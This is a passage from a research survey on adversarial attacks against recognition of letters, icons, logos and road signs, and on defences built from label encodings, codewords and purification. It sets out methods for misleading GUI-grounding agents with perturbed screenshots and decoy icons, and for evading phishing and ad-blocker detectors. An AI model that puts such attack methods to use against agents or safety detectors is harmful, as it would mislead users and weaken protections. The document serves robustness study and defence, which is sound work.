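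An adversarial pattern would be an odd case under such a law, because a police officer could still read the plate and the camera would still record it, and only the software would get the number wrong. A driver who printed the pattern on the plate itself probably could not rely on the plate still being readable, since WIOD's list of offences includes defacing a plate or changing its colour, whether or not anyone can still read it.

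## Tests on icons, logos and road signs

Any app can invent its own icons, and one meaning can be drawn in many ways, whereas a licence-plate reader chooses from a few dozen characters fixed in advance by an authority. The AdChoices logo, which advertising networks put on their ads, varies in this way. In *AdVersarial* (2018), Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues collected 41 AdChoices logos from ten news sites. Exact matching against 12 stored versions missed 33 of them.

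Icons have no spelling, so no dictionary can correct a misread one. They are also small. A 24 by 24 pixel icon covers about 0.03% of a 1920 by 1080 screen.

Much of the recent work on icons concerns graphical user interface (GUI) grounding, which means finding the place on a screenshot that matches an instruction such as "open settings". AI agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen need this for every click. The model returns coordinates, which are correct if they fall inside the right element. It therefore chooses among the elements on the screen rather than from a fixed list of classes.

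### Words and icons under the same attack

Zhao, Chen and Wang (2025), in *On the Robustness of GUI Grounding Models Against Image Attacks*, attacked three grounding models, SeeClick, OS-Atlas and UGround, on screenshots from phones, desktop computers and websites. They ran PGD for 100 steps and allowed each colour value to change by up to 16 steps out of 255. In the untargeted version, the attacker has access only to the image encoder $f$, the part of the model that turns a screenshot $s$ into numbers for the language model. The attack looks for the change $\delta$ that moves those numbers as far as possible:

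$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 16}\ \big\|f(s) - f(s+\delta)\big\|_2$$

This formula doesn't include the instruction, so one altered screenshot can cause errors on many different requests. Zhao and colleagues measure success as the relative loss of accuracy, as the study of Arabic letters does. The table gives the results at high resolution.

| Model and screen | Words found, no attack | Share lost | Icons found, no attack | Share lost |
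|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas, phone | 94.1% | 36.3% | 73.0% | 59.8% |
| OS-Atlas, desktop | 92.8% | 62.8% | 66.4% | 74.2% |
| OS-Atlas, web | 89.3% | 53.1% | 78.3% | 67.9% |
| UGround, phone | 96.2% | 22.6% | 83.9% | 44.1% |
| UGround, desktop | 94.9% | 45.7% | 75.7% | 66.0% |
| UGround, web | 91.9% | 29.3% | 78.3% | 40.3% |

Accuracy falls by a larger share on icons than on words in all six comparisons. Accuracy on icons also starts lower, so a drop of the same number of points is a larger share of it. In percentage points, the drop is still larger on icons in five of the six comparisons. The exception is OS-Atlas on desktop screens, where accuracy falls by 58 points on words and 49 on icons.

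The pattern does not hold at low resolution, where the models received about 200,000 pixels, a tenth of a 1920 by 1080 screen. Icons lost a larger share than words in only four of nine comparisons, including all three models on phones but none on websites. Shrinking the screenshots reduced accuracy even without an attack, cutting OS-Atlas's from 66% to 26% on desktop icons and from 89% to 43% on website text. The icons that the model could still find were probably the larger or more distinctive ones, which may be why the attack then removed a smaller share of them.

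In the targeted version, the attacker has full access to the model and tries to make it click a spot in the top left corner that covers 0.04% of the image. In 14 of 15 comparisons, this worked more often when the instruction asked for an icon than when it asked for text. At high resolution, UGround clicked the spot for 25.7% of desktop icons and 13.9% of desktop words. OS-Atlas almost never clicked it at that resolution, so each of its differences between icons and text amounts to only one or two icons. Zhao and colleagues suggest that OS-Atlas is harder to steer because it returns a box instead of a point. SeeClick was the easiest to steer, clicking the spot 76% of the time on average, but they tested it only at low resolution.

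The results fit the idea that icons are more fragile than words, but they don't show why. The comparison doesn't match icons and words by size or by the model's confidence before the attack, so small size alone might explain the difference.

### Look-alike icons beside the target

An attack on the whole screenshot requires some control over all of it, which a website can have. Tramèr and colleagues laid a pattern with 99% transparency over entire web pages, and it hid every ad in their 20 test screenshots from a network trained to find ads. Adding an extra icon to a page is simpler and needs no access to the model.

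Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?*, tested such decoys on 885 screenshots with instructions. An AI model proposes up to three icons from the screenshot, each with a description and a position. A second program searches a large collection of real interface icons for the closest match to each description and pastes it in. The grounding model then gets the original instruction. If it still clicks the right element after three such attempts, the attack adds more icons to the most promising one, for up to five rounds and 15 attempts in all.

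The earlier attacks on letters altered a symbol until a model mistook it for another. In a decoy attack, the attacker instead picks a symbol that the model already confuses with the target and places it next to the target, without altering either one. For example, a model asked to click an E might click an F placed beside it.

Two limits keep the test from becoming trivial:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(\hat{b}, b^*) < 0.10, \qquad \cos\big(\phi(e), \phi(e^*)\big) < 0.60$$

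The first limits the IoU of the boxes around the decoy, $\hat{b}$, and the target, $b^*$, which is the area they share divided by the area they cover together. Two squares of equal size side by side can overlap by about 18% of their width. The limit is looser for boxes of unequal size, since a decoy with more than ten times the target's area could cover the target completely. However, the program that proposes positions has instructions to avoid the target.

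The second limit caps the visual similarity between the decoy $e$ and the target $e^*$ at 0.60. An embedding model $\phi$ turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the cosine measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction, with 1 for identical pictures. The cap rules out exact copies of the target, which would give the instruction two right answers. Decoys still have to be fairly similar to the target to work. In a pilot with about 20 screenshots, the average similarity was only 0.22 and the decoys had almost no effect.

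But the cap compares how icons look, and icons that look different can mean the same thing. A second gear in another style could score below 0.60 and still be a correct answer to "open settings". Yang and colleagues report no test with human readers, so a person may accept some of the clicks they count as errors.

A miss is any click outside the target, and a hit is a click on a decoy. The table shows the share of screenshots with at least one miss or hit, using decoys chosen by trial against UI-TARS-1.5-7B.

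| Model | Missed, random icons | Missed, chosen decoys | Clicked a chosen decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 3% | 22.2% | 15.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | about 8% | 33.0% | 23.7% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | about 23% | 51.7% | 23.3% |

Each model was tested only on screenshots where it had clicked correctly before the attack. Of the 19 models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026, missed least often.

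The comparison with random icons somewhat overstates the attack's advantage. The figures for random icons stop after 15 icons in total, while the chosen decoys had up to 15 attempts with up to three icons each. The gap remains when Yang and colleagues count icons instead of attempts, since Claude's miss rate reached about 22% within six icons. Still, these rates are over many attempts, and a single attempt made UI-TARS miss only about 6% of the time.

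Clicks on a decoy are better evidence than misses that the decoys cause the errors. After the first miss on a screenshot, the researchers continued with the remaining attempts. With random icons, which were different each time, UI-TARS missed again in 58% of these attempts and clicked an added icon in fewer than 1%. Those screenshots were evidently hard for the model whichever icons were added. With chosen decoys, it missed equally often but clicked a decoy in 23% of the later attempts.

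The choice of icon seems to matter more than its position. When Yang and colleagues kept the chosen descriptions but placed the icons at random, the miss rate for UI-TARS fell only from 33.0% to 27.4%. Two other search methods with the same number of attempts produced miss rates of about 18%.

It made little difference which model the decoys were chosen against. Yang and colleagues chose one set by trial against UI-TARS and another against GUI-Owl. On each of the 19 models, the two sets produced miss rates within four percentage points of each other. GUI-Owl did no better against decoys chosen for UI-TARS than against those chosen for itself. This suggests that different models confuse the same icons, whereas noise computed on one network often fails on another. However, the same program proposed both sets, and its general method of picking similar-looking icons may matter more than the trials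 against a particular model.

In the Qwen3-VL family, the miss rate fell from 38.5% for the smallest model to 25.5% for the largest. But among models trained specifically to operate interfaces, OpenCUA-32B did worse than the smaller OpenCUA-7B.

### Changes that nobody meant as an attack

Some of the misses with random icons probably reflect how unsteady these models are in general. In *GUI-Perturbed*, Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) changed saved web pages in ways any user might encounter. They took 390 steps from real browsing tasks and rendered each page unchanged, with new styles and reordered buttons, at 70% zoom, and with smaller text. They tested three models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B that differ only in later training.

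Zooming out lowered the models' accuracy by between 3 and 8 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant in nine of twelve comparisons. New styles changed 698 of 4,680 outcomes, almost as many as the 726 changed by zooming out, but average accuracy barely moved because 378 went from right to wrong and 320 from wrong to right. Smaller text changed about one outcome in ten, also with little net loss.

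If a harmless restyling changes 15% of outcomes, an attacker in the decoy tests who can try 15 versions of a screen and keep the one on which the model does worst will find some misses even if the model never confuses the decoy with the target. Clicks on the decoy itself are much harder to explain this way.

*GUI-Perturbed* also describes confusions between similar elements. A model can mistake a spreadsheet's formula bar for the browser's search bar, because both are white rectangles near the top of the screen. Many interface elements have nearly the same shape, so people tell them apart by what surrounds them, which the models did poorly. When the instruction named the target by its neighbour ("the button above X") instead of its label, UI-TARS's accuracy fell from 91% to 35%, and that of the best of the three models fell from 93% to 66%.

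Training on altered pages did not fix this. Adjusting a small part of UI-TARS's weights using up to 25,000 examples made accuracy slightly worse. The researchers tried only this one training method, which takes little compute, so fuller retraining might do better.

### Logos in ad blockers

Logo detectors have a narrower task than grounding models because they look for particular marks, but they still have to accept every variant of a mark and reject everything else on the web. Some ad blockers look for the AdChoices logo because advertising networks add it to comply with disclosure rules. Tramèr and colleagues attacked several methods of detecting it.

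One method, average hashing, shrinks an image to a fixed size and records whether each pixel is brighter than the average. It then compares these bits with those of a stored logo. It missed 3 of the 41 unaltered logos and raised 3 false alarms on 824 other images. Faint noise rarely moves a pixel past the average, so changes that are small by the usual distance measures have little effect. But adding up to three transparent rows or columns to the logo evaded it every time without changing how the page looked. The empty border moves the strokes within the frame, as shifting the E by one column did in the theory section.

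The ad blocker could also use Tesseract to read the logo's text. It accepted any result fewer than five edits away from "AdChoices", which is generous for a nine-letter word. Even so, changes with an ℓ2 size of at most 2 caused it to reject the text every time. A neural network that searched ad frames for the logo missed 5 of 29 before any attack and failed completely under changes with an ℓ∞ size of at most 4/255.

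These test sets are small, but success rates of 100% leave little doubt that the attacks work. The attacker is also in an unusually strong position, because anyone can download an ad blocker and study its model, and the advertising network supplies the logo. Tramèr and colleagues also drew unobtrusive shapes that the detectors mistook for the logo. A website could detect a visitor's ad blocker by checking whether it removes these shapes.

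### Logos on phishing pages

Phishing pages imitate a company's website to steal passwords. One kind of detector compares the logo on a page with a list of known brands, and flags the page if the logo matches a brand but the web address doesn't belong to that brand. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, tested seven detectors on real phishing pages, using a set of 451,514 pages for most of the detectors.

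Logo detectors made errors even when nobody had deliberately altered the logos, because some pages imitated brands that were not on the detectors' lists. Phishpedia, one of these detectors, caught 88.0% of the pages that imitated listed brands. It caught 70.5% of all pages, which implies that it caught 31% of those that imitated other brands. Even for listed brands, the detector needed every version of the logo. It caught 74.5% of the pages that imitated those brands before the researchers added newer versions.

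Ji and colleagues then altered the logos of 110 brands and paired the pages with misspelled web addresses. The table shows how many of these pages Phishpedia flagged.

| Change to the logo | Pages flagged |
|---|---|
| None | 67.7% |
| Rotation | 65.9% |
| PGD noise | 58.3% |
| Capitals swapped for small letters or the reverse | 35.6% |
| Different font | 34.7% |
| Blur | 32.2% |
| Different colours | 17.9% |

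Plain visible edits did far more damage than noise. However, Ji and colleagues computed the noise on one model and tested it on others, so an attacker with access to Phishpedia could probably make more effective noise. A guarantee for small pixel changes would not cover a swap between "FACEBOOK" and "facebook", which differ in almost every pixel but name the same company. Ji and colleagues checked 500 altered images by hand but ran no study with users, who might notice some of the changes.

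Criminals appear to prefer such simple tricks. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) lists the notable features of 100 phishing pages that a commercial detector handled poorly. The most common were a restyled company name, on 25 pages, and a blurry logo, on 23. According to the study, nobody can be sure that these features caused the failures, since only the attackers know what they intended.

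If a logo is made of letters, a detector can also check its spelling. PhishIntention, a detector related to Phishpedia, uses information from text recognition. It gave one altered Facebook logo a similarity of 0.92, while Phishpedia gave it 0.78, below the 0.83 needed for a match. PhishIntention flagged fewer pages overall, partly because it also requires a login form.

### Road signs on real roads

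Road signs are more like letters than like icons, because an authority decides which signs exist and how each is drawn, and several speed-limit signs differ in a single digit. As with marks on a licence plate, adversarial changes to a sign have to fool the recognition system on the road, not just in an image file.

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, built on a method by Sitawarin and colleagues to do this. They trained their own networks on German speed-limit signs in eight categories, and used them to search for a change $\varepsilon$ that makes a sign $x$ look like a chosen wrong sign $\tilde{y}$:

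$$\min_{\varepsilon}\ \frac{c}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \tilde{L}\big(\theta,\, t_i(x + M\varepsilon),\, \tilde{y}\big) + \max\big(\|\varepsilon\|_p,\, \varepsilon_{\min}\big) + c_{gs} L_{gs}$$

The mask $M$ confines the change to the sign. Each $t_i$ randomly changes the perspective, brightness and size, and the loss $\tilde{L}$ is low if the network still misclassifies the sign afterwards. The second term penalises the size of the change only above $\varepsilon_{\min}$, because very faint marks would be lost in printing. The last term penalises colour. A speed-limit sign has black digits on white, so a red speck would stand out, whereas grey patches can pass for wear or sun damage.

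Morgulis and colleagues drew a new batch of transformations at every step, then enlarged and printed the result. They report that the signs consistently fooled a production car in drive-by tests, although they had first expected fewer than 5% to work on an unknown system. They had no access to the car's software and saw only the speed limit it displayed. The changes to the signs had to be fairly strong to work under these conditions, so they were visible.

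A result on one car is weak evidence about other cars. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published attacks on four vehicle models from top-selling US brands. They estimate that their test applies to at least a third of the sign-reading systems sold in the US in 2023. The attacks used stickers to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph sign from the car. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, training model and vehicle, 28 had no effect and two worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The researchers had first reproduced the attacks on academic models, with results similar to or better than the originals, so faulty copies don't explain the failures.

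Wang and colleagues trace part of the gap to memory. Once these cars have recognised a sign, they remember it until they have passed it. To hide a sign, the stickers must therefore work at every moment when the car could detect it. Suppose there are $n$ such moments and the attack works at each with probability $p$, independently of the others. Then

$$P_{\text{hide}} = p^n, \qquad P_{\text{fake}} = 1 - (1-p)^n,$$

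where the second formula is for an attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there. With $p = 0.9$ and ten moments, hiding succeeds 35% of the time and faking almost always. Neighbouring video frames look alike, so real attempts aren't independent and hiding is probably easier than this suggests. Still, when Wang and colleagues took memory into account, some attacks with published success rates of 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even with full access to the model.

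Memory thus protects the car against missing a sign but makes false signs more dangerous, because the car only has to mistake a poster for a sign once. On the four vehicles, Wang and colleagues tested only attacks that hide signs, so the low overall rate doesn't cover such posters or signs that the car reads as a different speed limit, as in the 2019 test. The effect of a misread speed limit would depend on whether the car keeps its first reading or replaces it as it gets closer.

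## Trials of defences that use the similarity between labels

Training on one-hot targets penalises a network equally for assigning probability to Q or to X when the correct label is O. Sun and colleagues propose replacing these targets with encodings that preserve the relations between labels, such as natural-language encodings. They report in their abstract that experiments and an analysis of Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast a network's output can change with its input, support this idea, especially for symbol recognition.

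They argue partly from a comparison with human vision, claiming that adversarial examples do not affect the visual system of mammals and that one-hot outputs have no anatomical basis. The first claim is too strong, because adversarial noise shifted people's choices in experiments by Elsayed and colleagues and by Veerabadran and colleagues. People are still much harder to fool than networks, but the two differ in so many ways that the comparison doesn't show that the labels are the cause.

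Sun and colleagues also argue that CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text, closely resembles human visual cognition. But CLIP, like nearly all neural networks, is vulnerable to small perturbations, and *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) sets out to defend it against them. Learning from language instead of a fixed list of classes is therefore not enough to make a model robust.

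Language may also capture the wrong kind of similarity. A fox and a dog are related in meaning and look somewhat alike, but the word "one" is probably closer in meaning to "two" than to "seven", while a handwritten 1 looks more like a 7. Targets for symbols would need to reflect their shapes. *Beyond Categorical Label Representations for Image Classification* (2021) found that robustness improved when the target was a spectrogram of a voice pronouncing the class name. The sound of a name carries little information about what an object looks like, so the gain probably came from the size and complexity of the targets rather than from any similarity between classes.

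### O, Q and X with three kinds of target

Suppose an alphabet consists of O, Q and X, and a network outputs the letter whose target is closest to its output. With one-hot targets, O is (1, 0, 0), Q is (0, 1, 0) and X is (0, 0, 1), so any two targets are √2, or 1.41, apart. Similarity-based targets could be O = (1, 0), Q = (0.8, 0.6) and X = (−1, 0), so that O is 0.63 from Q and 2 from X. A designer who prefers to separate similar letters could use the binary codewords O = 11110000, Q = 00001111 and X = 11001100. The Hamming distance between two codewords, which is the number of positions in which they differ, is then eight between O and Q and four between X and each of the others.

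To turn an O into a Q, an attacker has to move the output more than halfway to the target for Q. With one-hot targets, the attacker only has to raise the output for Q above the output for O. With the similarity-based targets, the output only has to move by 0.32. With the codewords, the attacker has to reverse five of the eight outputs to turn the O into a Q, or three to turn it into an X.

The codewords for O and Q differ in all eight outputs, so a network that classifies both letters correctly must change all eight when a Q's tail is present. An attacker who alters the pixels of an O to add a faint tail may therefore move all eight outputs together, even though the large difference makes these codewords look safest.

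Lipschitz continuity makes this argument precise. A network $f$ has a Lipschitz constant $L$ if, for any two images,

$$\|f(x) - f(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\|.$$

If two images are a distance $d$ apart and the network maps them exactly to targets that are $D$ apart, then $L$ must be at least $D/d$. An attacker has to move the output by at least $D/2$, which requires changing the image by at least $D/(2L)$. Suppose O and Q differ in 16 black-and-white pixels, an ℓ2 distance of 4, and X differs from each of them in 100 pixels, a distance of 10. For each set of targets, the table gives the smallest possible $L$ and the largest change to an O that the network is then certain to withstand.

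| Targets | Smallest $L$ | Guarantee against Q | Guarantee against X |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 0.35 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Similar letters close together | 0.20 | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| Similar letters far apart | 0.71 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

No set of targets can guarantee more than 2 against Q. Moving the two targets apart increases $D$, but it increases the required $L$ just as much, so the half-distance limit from the theory section still applies. The targets do affect the other pairs. With one-hot targets, the network must be steep to separate O from Q, which differ only slightly, and this steepness also weakens its guarantee against X. Similarity-based targets allow a flatter network that is much safer against X and slightly less safe against Q.

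This gives limited support to the proposal by Sun and colleagues. If the distances between targets are proportional to the distances between images, every pair can reach its half-distance limit. But trained networks are usually much steeper than they need to be, so only experiments can show whether different targets help in practice.

### Long codes and an attack that broke them

Several defences use longer targets without considering which classes are similar. In *Multi-way Encoding for Robustness*, Kim, Bargal and colleagues (2019) gave each class a random vector of 2,000 numbers at right angles to all the others, so every pair of classes is equally distant. They wanted to make attacks built on one network less likely to work on another. With one-hot targets and cross-entropy loss, the gradient for the logit of class $i$ is $p_i - t_i$, the predicted probability minus the target. It is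 always negative for the right class and positive for every other, so the gradients of any two such networks start from the same pattern of signs. Kim and colleagues argue that this shared pattern helps attacks transfer.

A test on MNIST used the fast gradient sign method with a budget of 0.2. When the attack came from a network with a different architecture but the same encoding, accuracy was 56.8% with one-hot targets and 82.9% with random codes. When the attacker had full access, accuracy was 34.9% with one-hot targets and 54.9% with random codes.

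Much of the protection against transferred attacks came from a mismatch between the label encodings of the attacked network and the network used to create the attack. A one-hot network still classified 93.6% of the digits correctly when the attack was created on a network with random codes. The method also depended on long codes and a different loss function. A network with random codes but only ten outputs and the usual softmax scored 48.7% in a test where the full method scored 88.7%.

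Kim and colleagues also combined the codes with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network kept 52.4% accuracy under projected gradient descent with 50 restarts, compared with 44.9% for the network released by Mądry and colleagues. Attacks that don't use gradients did no better, which is some evidence that the gain is real. However, the two networks came from different research groups, so other differences in training may have contributed.

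Error-correcting output codes also give each class a long codeword, but they use only the values 1 and −1. Engineers designed such codes so that a receiver could recover a message after noise had flipped a few of its bits. Verma and Swami proposed them as a defence in 2019, using small separate networks to compute different parts of the codeword. In their tests on CIFAR-10, the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on 29% of images, compared with 100% when it was used against a one-hot network.

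Zhang, Tondi and colleagues (2020), in *Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes*, found that this attack was poorly suited to the defence. The defence chooses a class by multiplying the outputs by each codeword and adding up the results, so an attack on these sums has little information about individual outputs. Their own attack therefore works on the logits before this step and always tries to change the one that agrees least with the target class's codeword. They tried both attacks on 300 images per dataset, each with a randomly chosen wrong class as the target. The table shows the success rates at the strongest settings, including those for 32 classes of German traffic signs.

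| Images | New attack on codes | Carlini–Wagner on codes | Carlini–Wagner on one-hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 93.3% | 42.3% | 81.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.6% | 92.6% | 100% |
| MNIST | 72.3% | 57.6% | 78.0% |

The gap between the two attacks was largest on the signs, which had codewords of 32 bits instead of 16. The longer codes mostly protected the signs from the older attack, so testing with that attack alone would have made the codes look more protective than they were.

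The codes may still have helped a little. On the signs, the new attack changed pixels by a root mean square of about 2.9 steps out of 255, compared with 1.9 for the attack on the one-hot network. On MNIST, the figures were about 19 and 14. The comparison is rough because the attacks and some of the images were different.

Verma and Swami had also found that their network was often unsure about attacked images, which could help a defender detect them. Zhang and colleagues made the network confident in its wrong answers by continuing their attack after the answer had changed. On CIFAR-10, its average confidence in the wrong class rose to 99.3%, compared with 90.8% in the right class on unaltered images, and the attack still succeeded 82.7% of the time.

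### Softened labels and hidden gradients

A softened label keeps most of the weight on the right class and gives the rest to other classes. One way to produce such labels is to train a teacher network on ordinary one-hot targets and use its probabilities as targets for a second network, the student. A temperature $\tau$ controls how soft they are:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

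Suppose the teacher's logits for an image of an O are 12 for O, 7 for Q and 0 for X. At $\tau = 1$, the label is 99.3% O and 0.7% Q, which is almost one-hot. At $\tau = 5$, it is 69% O, 25% Q and 6% X, so the student learns that this O looks more like a Q than an X. At $\tau = 50$, it is 37% O, 34% Q and 29% X, and most of that information is gone.

*LTD* (Chen and Lee, 2021) combined such labels with adversarial training and tested the result with AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 53.1% to 55.1% with one training method and from 56.2% to 56.9% with another. It rose from 28.9% to 31.1% on CIFAR-100 and from 38.1% to 42.1% on ImageNet. The paper uses ambiguous handwritten digits to explain why one-hot labels are imprecise, but all its experiments used photographs.

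The temperature tests suggest that similarity between classes explains only part of the gain. With the first training method on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was already 54.4% at a temperature of $\tau = 1$, where a confident teacher's labels are nearly one-hot. Raising the temperature to 5 added only 0.7 percentage points.

At a temperature of 15, robust accuracy fell to zero. The network still classified 94.7% of unaltered photographs correctly, and during training its accuracy on attacked images had been close to 100%. Chen and Lee attribute this to gradient masking, in which an attacker can no longer use the gradient to find small changes that cause errors, even though such changes still exist. The training attack couldn't find them, so the network never learned to resist them, but AutoAttack found them every time.

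An earlier defence called defensive distillation had failed for the same reason. It trained the student at a high temperature and then used it at a temperature of 1. Suppose the training temperature is 20 and the student learns to give an image of an O a 99% probability of being an O and a 1% probability of being a Q. The two logits divided by 20 must differ by 4.6, so the logits differ by 92. At a temperature of 1, the probability of Q is about $10^{-40}$ and the gradient of the loss is practically zero, so an attack that follows this gradient barely changes the image. The Carlini–Wagner attack broke the defence by following the difference between the logits, which still changes with every pixel. Chen and Lee avoid the problem by changing the teacher's temperature and keeping the student's at 1.

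Defences that replace one-hot targets are especially prone to this kind of false success. They change the last layer and the loss, where a gradient attack starts its calculation, so a standard attack may fail only because it was designed for a different loss. A convincing test needs an attack designed for the new outputs, attacks that do not use gradients, and attacks built on other networks. Researchers should also check, as Kim and colleagues did, that the success rate reaches 100% when the budget is unlimited.

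### Pushing similar symbols apart

Jaiswal, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *MUTE*, gave the most similar classes the most different codewords. To measure similarity, they trained a separate network to reproduce the images of each class. If the network for 4s can also reproduce 9s well, the two classes count as similar. A search program then chose codewords to maximise

$$W_{\min} H_{\min} + \sum_{i<j} W_{ij} H_{ij},$$

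where $H_{ij}$ is the Hamming distance between the codewords of classes $i$ and $j$, $W_{ij}$ is larger for similar classes, and $H_{\min}$ is the smallest distance between any two codewords. The codewords have the same length as one-hot targets, so the network doesn't grow. For ten digits, each has four 1s and six 0s, and any two differ in at least four positions. One-hot targets always differ in two.

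Jaiswal and colleagues report over 98% accuracy on MNIST under the fast gradient sign method with a budget of 0.2, without adversarial training. They compare this with 88.7% for the random codes of Kim and colleagues. But the 88.7% comes from an attack built on another network, and the same random-code network scored only 54.9% when the attacker had full access. Jaiswal and colleagues use the attacked digits as a test set alongside blurred and noisy ones, and don't specify which network they used to create them. If it was a one-hot network, the result shows only that the attack transferred badly. If they attacked each network directly, such a high score for an undefended network would suggest hidden gradients. An attack with repeated steps could have helped to distinguish between these explanations, but they didn't try one.

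They also ran tests with 10,000 colour icons in 50 classes, where different companies draw the same object in different styles. One experiment tested the networks on new subtypes of icons in blurred, speckled or colour-inverted images. The new codewords raised the average accuracy of AlexNet, an older network, from 21.9% to between 32.7% and 34.5%. The average accuracy of the newer ResNeXt stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 34.7%.

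The experiment also compared codewords chosen with and without the similarity weights. The weights raised accuracy in three of eight comparisons and lowered it in five, including both AlexNet comparisons. The improvement therefore seems to come from greater distances between codewords in general, and is not evidence that similar icons in particular need codewords that are far apart. The experiment tested ordinary image damage rather than attacks.

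Nouri (2026), in *Confusion-Adaptive Margin Learning for Handwritten Letter Recognition*, kept the usual targets and added a penalty for particular pairs. A preliminary network read 6,240 letters that it hadn't seen in training, and Nouri selected the eight pairs that it confused most. It mixed up I and L 104 times and G and Q 38 times, but none of the other six pairs, such as U and V or D and O, more than nine times. During the final training, an image of an L had to match the network's internal direction for L better than its direction for I by a margin $m$:

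$$\cos(z, w_L) - \cos(z, w_I) \ge m$$

Here $z$ is the network's internal description of the image, and $w_L$ and $w_I$ are the network's weights for L and I. The margin was 0.20 for I/L, the most confused pair, and between 0.10 and 0.14 for the other pairs. The loss increased when the network fell short of the margin.

An otherwise identical network without the margins made 908 errors on 20,800 test letters, 614 of them within the eight pairs. With the margins, errors within the pairs fell to 605. Errors between I and L fell from 344 to 334, but those between G and Q rose from 137 to 145. Overall, the network with the margins corrected 124 errors and made 116 new ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. The two networks also showed no statistically significant difference on letters with ten kinds of ordinary damage, such as blur, noise and thicker strokes.

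Nouri ran no adversarial attack, so the experiment can't show whether the margins make letters harder to attack. The failure on clean letters is still informative because the network did learn to meet the margins more often, with the share of training comparisons that fell short dropping from 23% to 9%. A network can separate the training examples of I and L more widely and still be unable to read a new vertical stroke that could be either letter. A clearly written L has a foot that the network can use, so margins might help more against attacks on such letters if the training also included attacked images.

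### Which errors matter

Whether to place similar labels close together or far apart depends partly on how much harm confusing them would do. Similar animal classes often have similar meanings, so mistaking one kind of fox for another may be a minor error. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) uses this structure by adding parent classes to the training, whereas earlier defences considered only individual categories such as "kit fox".

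Letters rarely work this way, because their shapes have little to do with their meanings. In a serial number, reading O as Q is just as wrong as reading it as X, and harder to notice. Keeping similar letters close together therefore makes sense mainly when the difference matters little, as between "c" and "C", or when a later stage can resolve it, for example by showing a clerk both O and Q. For licence plates and amounts of money, where every character counts, making errors between similar symbols rare is more useful. But the trials of codewords and margins haven't shown that pushing such symbols apart achieves this under a strong attack.

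Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, avoid using similarity as a stand-in for harm. The developer fills in a cost matrix $C$, in which $C_{ij}$ is the cost of an attacker turning class $i$ into class $j$. For every training image, the method calculates a lower bound $J_{ij}$ on how far the score for the true class stays above the score for $j$ under any change within the budget. If this bound is positive, no attack within the budget can produce that error. Training then minimises the ordinary loss plus a penalty, which for a single image of class $i$ is proportional to

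$$\log\Big(1 + \sum_{j} C_{ij}\, e^{-J_{ij}}\Big).$$

Errors with a cost of zero add nothing to the sum, so the network is trained to resist only the others. The table shows the share of relevant MNIST test digits for which the method could not rule out the chosen errors at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2. The comparison network was trained to resist all errors equally.

| Errors that count | All errors equal | Cost-sensitive |
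|---|---|---|
| 0 read as 2 | 0.92% | 0.31% |
| 4 read as 9 | 10.08% | 1.02% |
| 8 read as anything else | 22.28% | 5.75% |
| Anything else read as 1 | 2.23% | 0.14% |
| The ten most vulnerable pairs | 11.14% | 7.02% |
| Any error on an odd digit | 14.45% | 9.97% |

Accuracy on unaltered digits barely changed. The number of 4s without a guarantee against being read as 9 fell from about 99 to 10 out of 982. The improvement was smaller when more kinds of error counted, falling from 90% for this one pair to 31% for all errors on odd digits, which suggests that the network's capacity is limited. Similarity still determines which errors are hard to rule out. In the comparison network, only 0.26% of 1s lacked a guarantee against being read as 9, while about 10% of 9s lacked one against being read as 4.

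These results are guarantees, so hidden gradients can't inflate them. But a missing guarantee doesn't mean that an attack exists, and some of the improvement may come from tighter bounds rather than a safer network. The guarantees also cover only the errors that the developer listed. If a network is trained to avoid reading 4s as 9s, an attacker may still be able to make it read a 4 as another digit.

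Zhang and Evans also tested costs that model a check forger who wants to raise an amount. Misreading a digit as a larger one cost the square of the difference, so reading a 1 as a 7 cost 36 and reading a 1 as a 2 cost 1. The average cost of the errors that the method could not rule out fell from 2.245 to 0.947 per digit.

However, the matrix has a separate cost for each digit error, and the value of a digit on a check depends on its position. Changing 100 to 200 gains the forger $100, while changing 901 to 907 gains only $6, yet the second change is 36 times worse according to the matrix. Software that reads whole amounts would need costs based on those amounts.

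## Trials of defences that clean the image or redesign the symbol

Besides changing the training targets, a defender can clean each image before the model reads it (purification) or redesign the symbol so that it is harder to attack. Both defences suit symbols better than photographs, because a glyph has a simple shape that software might restore, and people decide how printed symbols look.

### Counting pieces and holes

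The simplest way to clean a character is binarisation, but it can't undo a pixel that an attacker has flipped completely. Another approach uses topology, the study of properties that stay the same when a shape bends or stretches, such as the number of connected pieces and holes. *PFlow-T* (2026) notes that a 1 has no holes, a 0 has one and an 8 has two. In the theory section, shifting the E by one column changed 14 pixels, but the E was still one piece without holes.

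In a grey image, these counts depend on how dark a pixel must be to count as ink. Persistent homology therefore counts pieces and holes at every threshold and records how long each one lasts. Suppose the digit 0 is drawn in full ink, with a value of 1, and an attack adds a speck of value 0.3 beside it. As the threshold rises from 0 to 1, the speck disappears at 0.3, while the ring and its hole last until 1. Ignoring short-lived features therefore removes the speck and keeps the hole. It would not remove a fully black speck, which would last as long as the ring.

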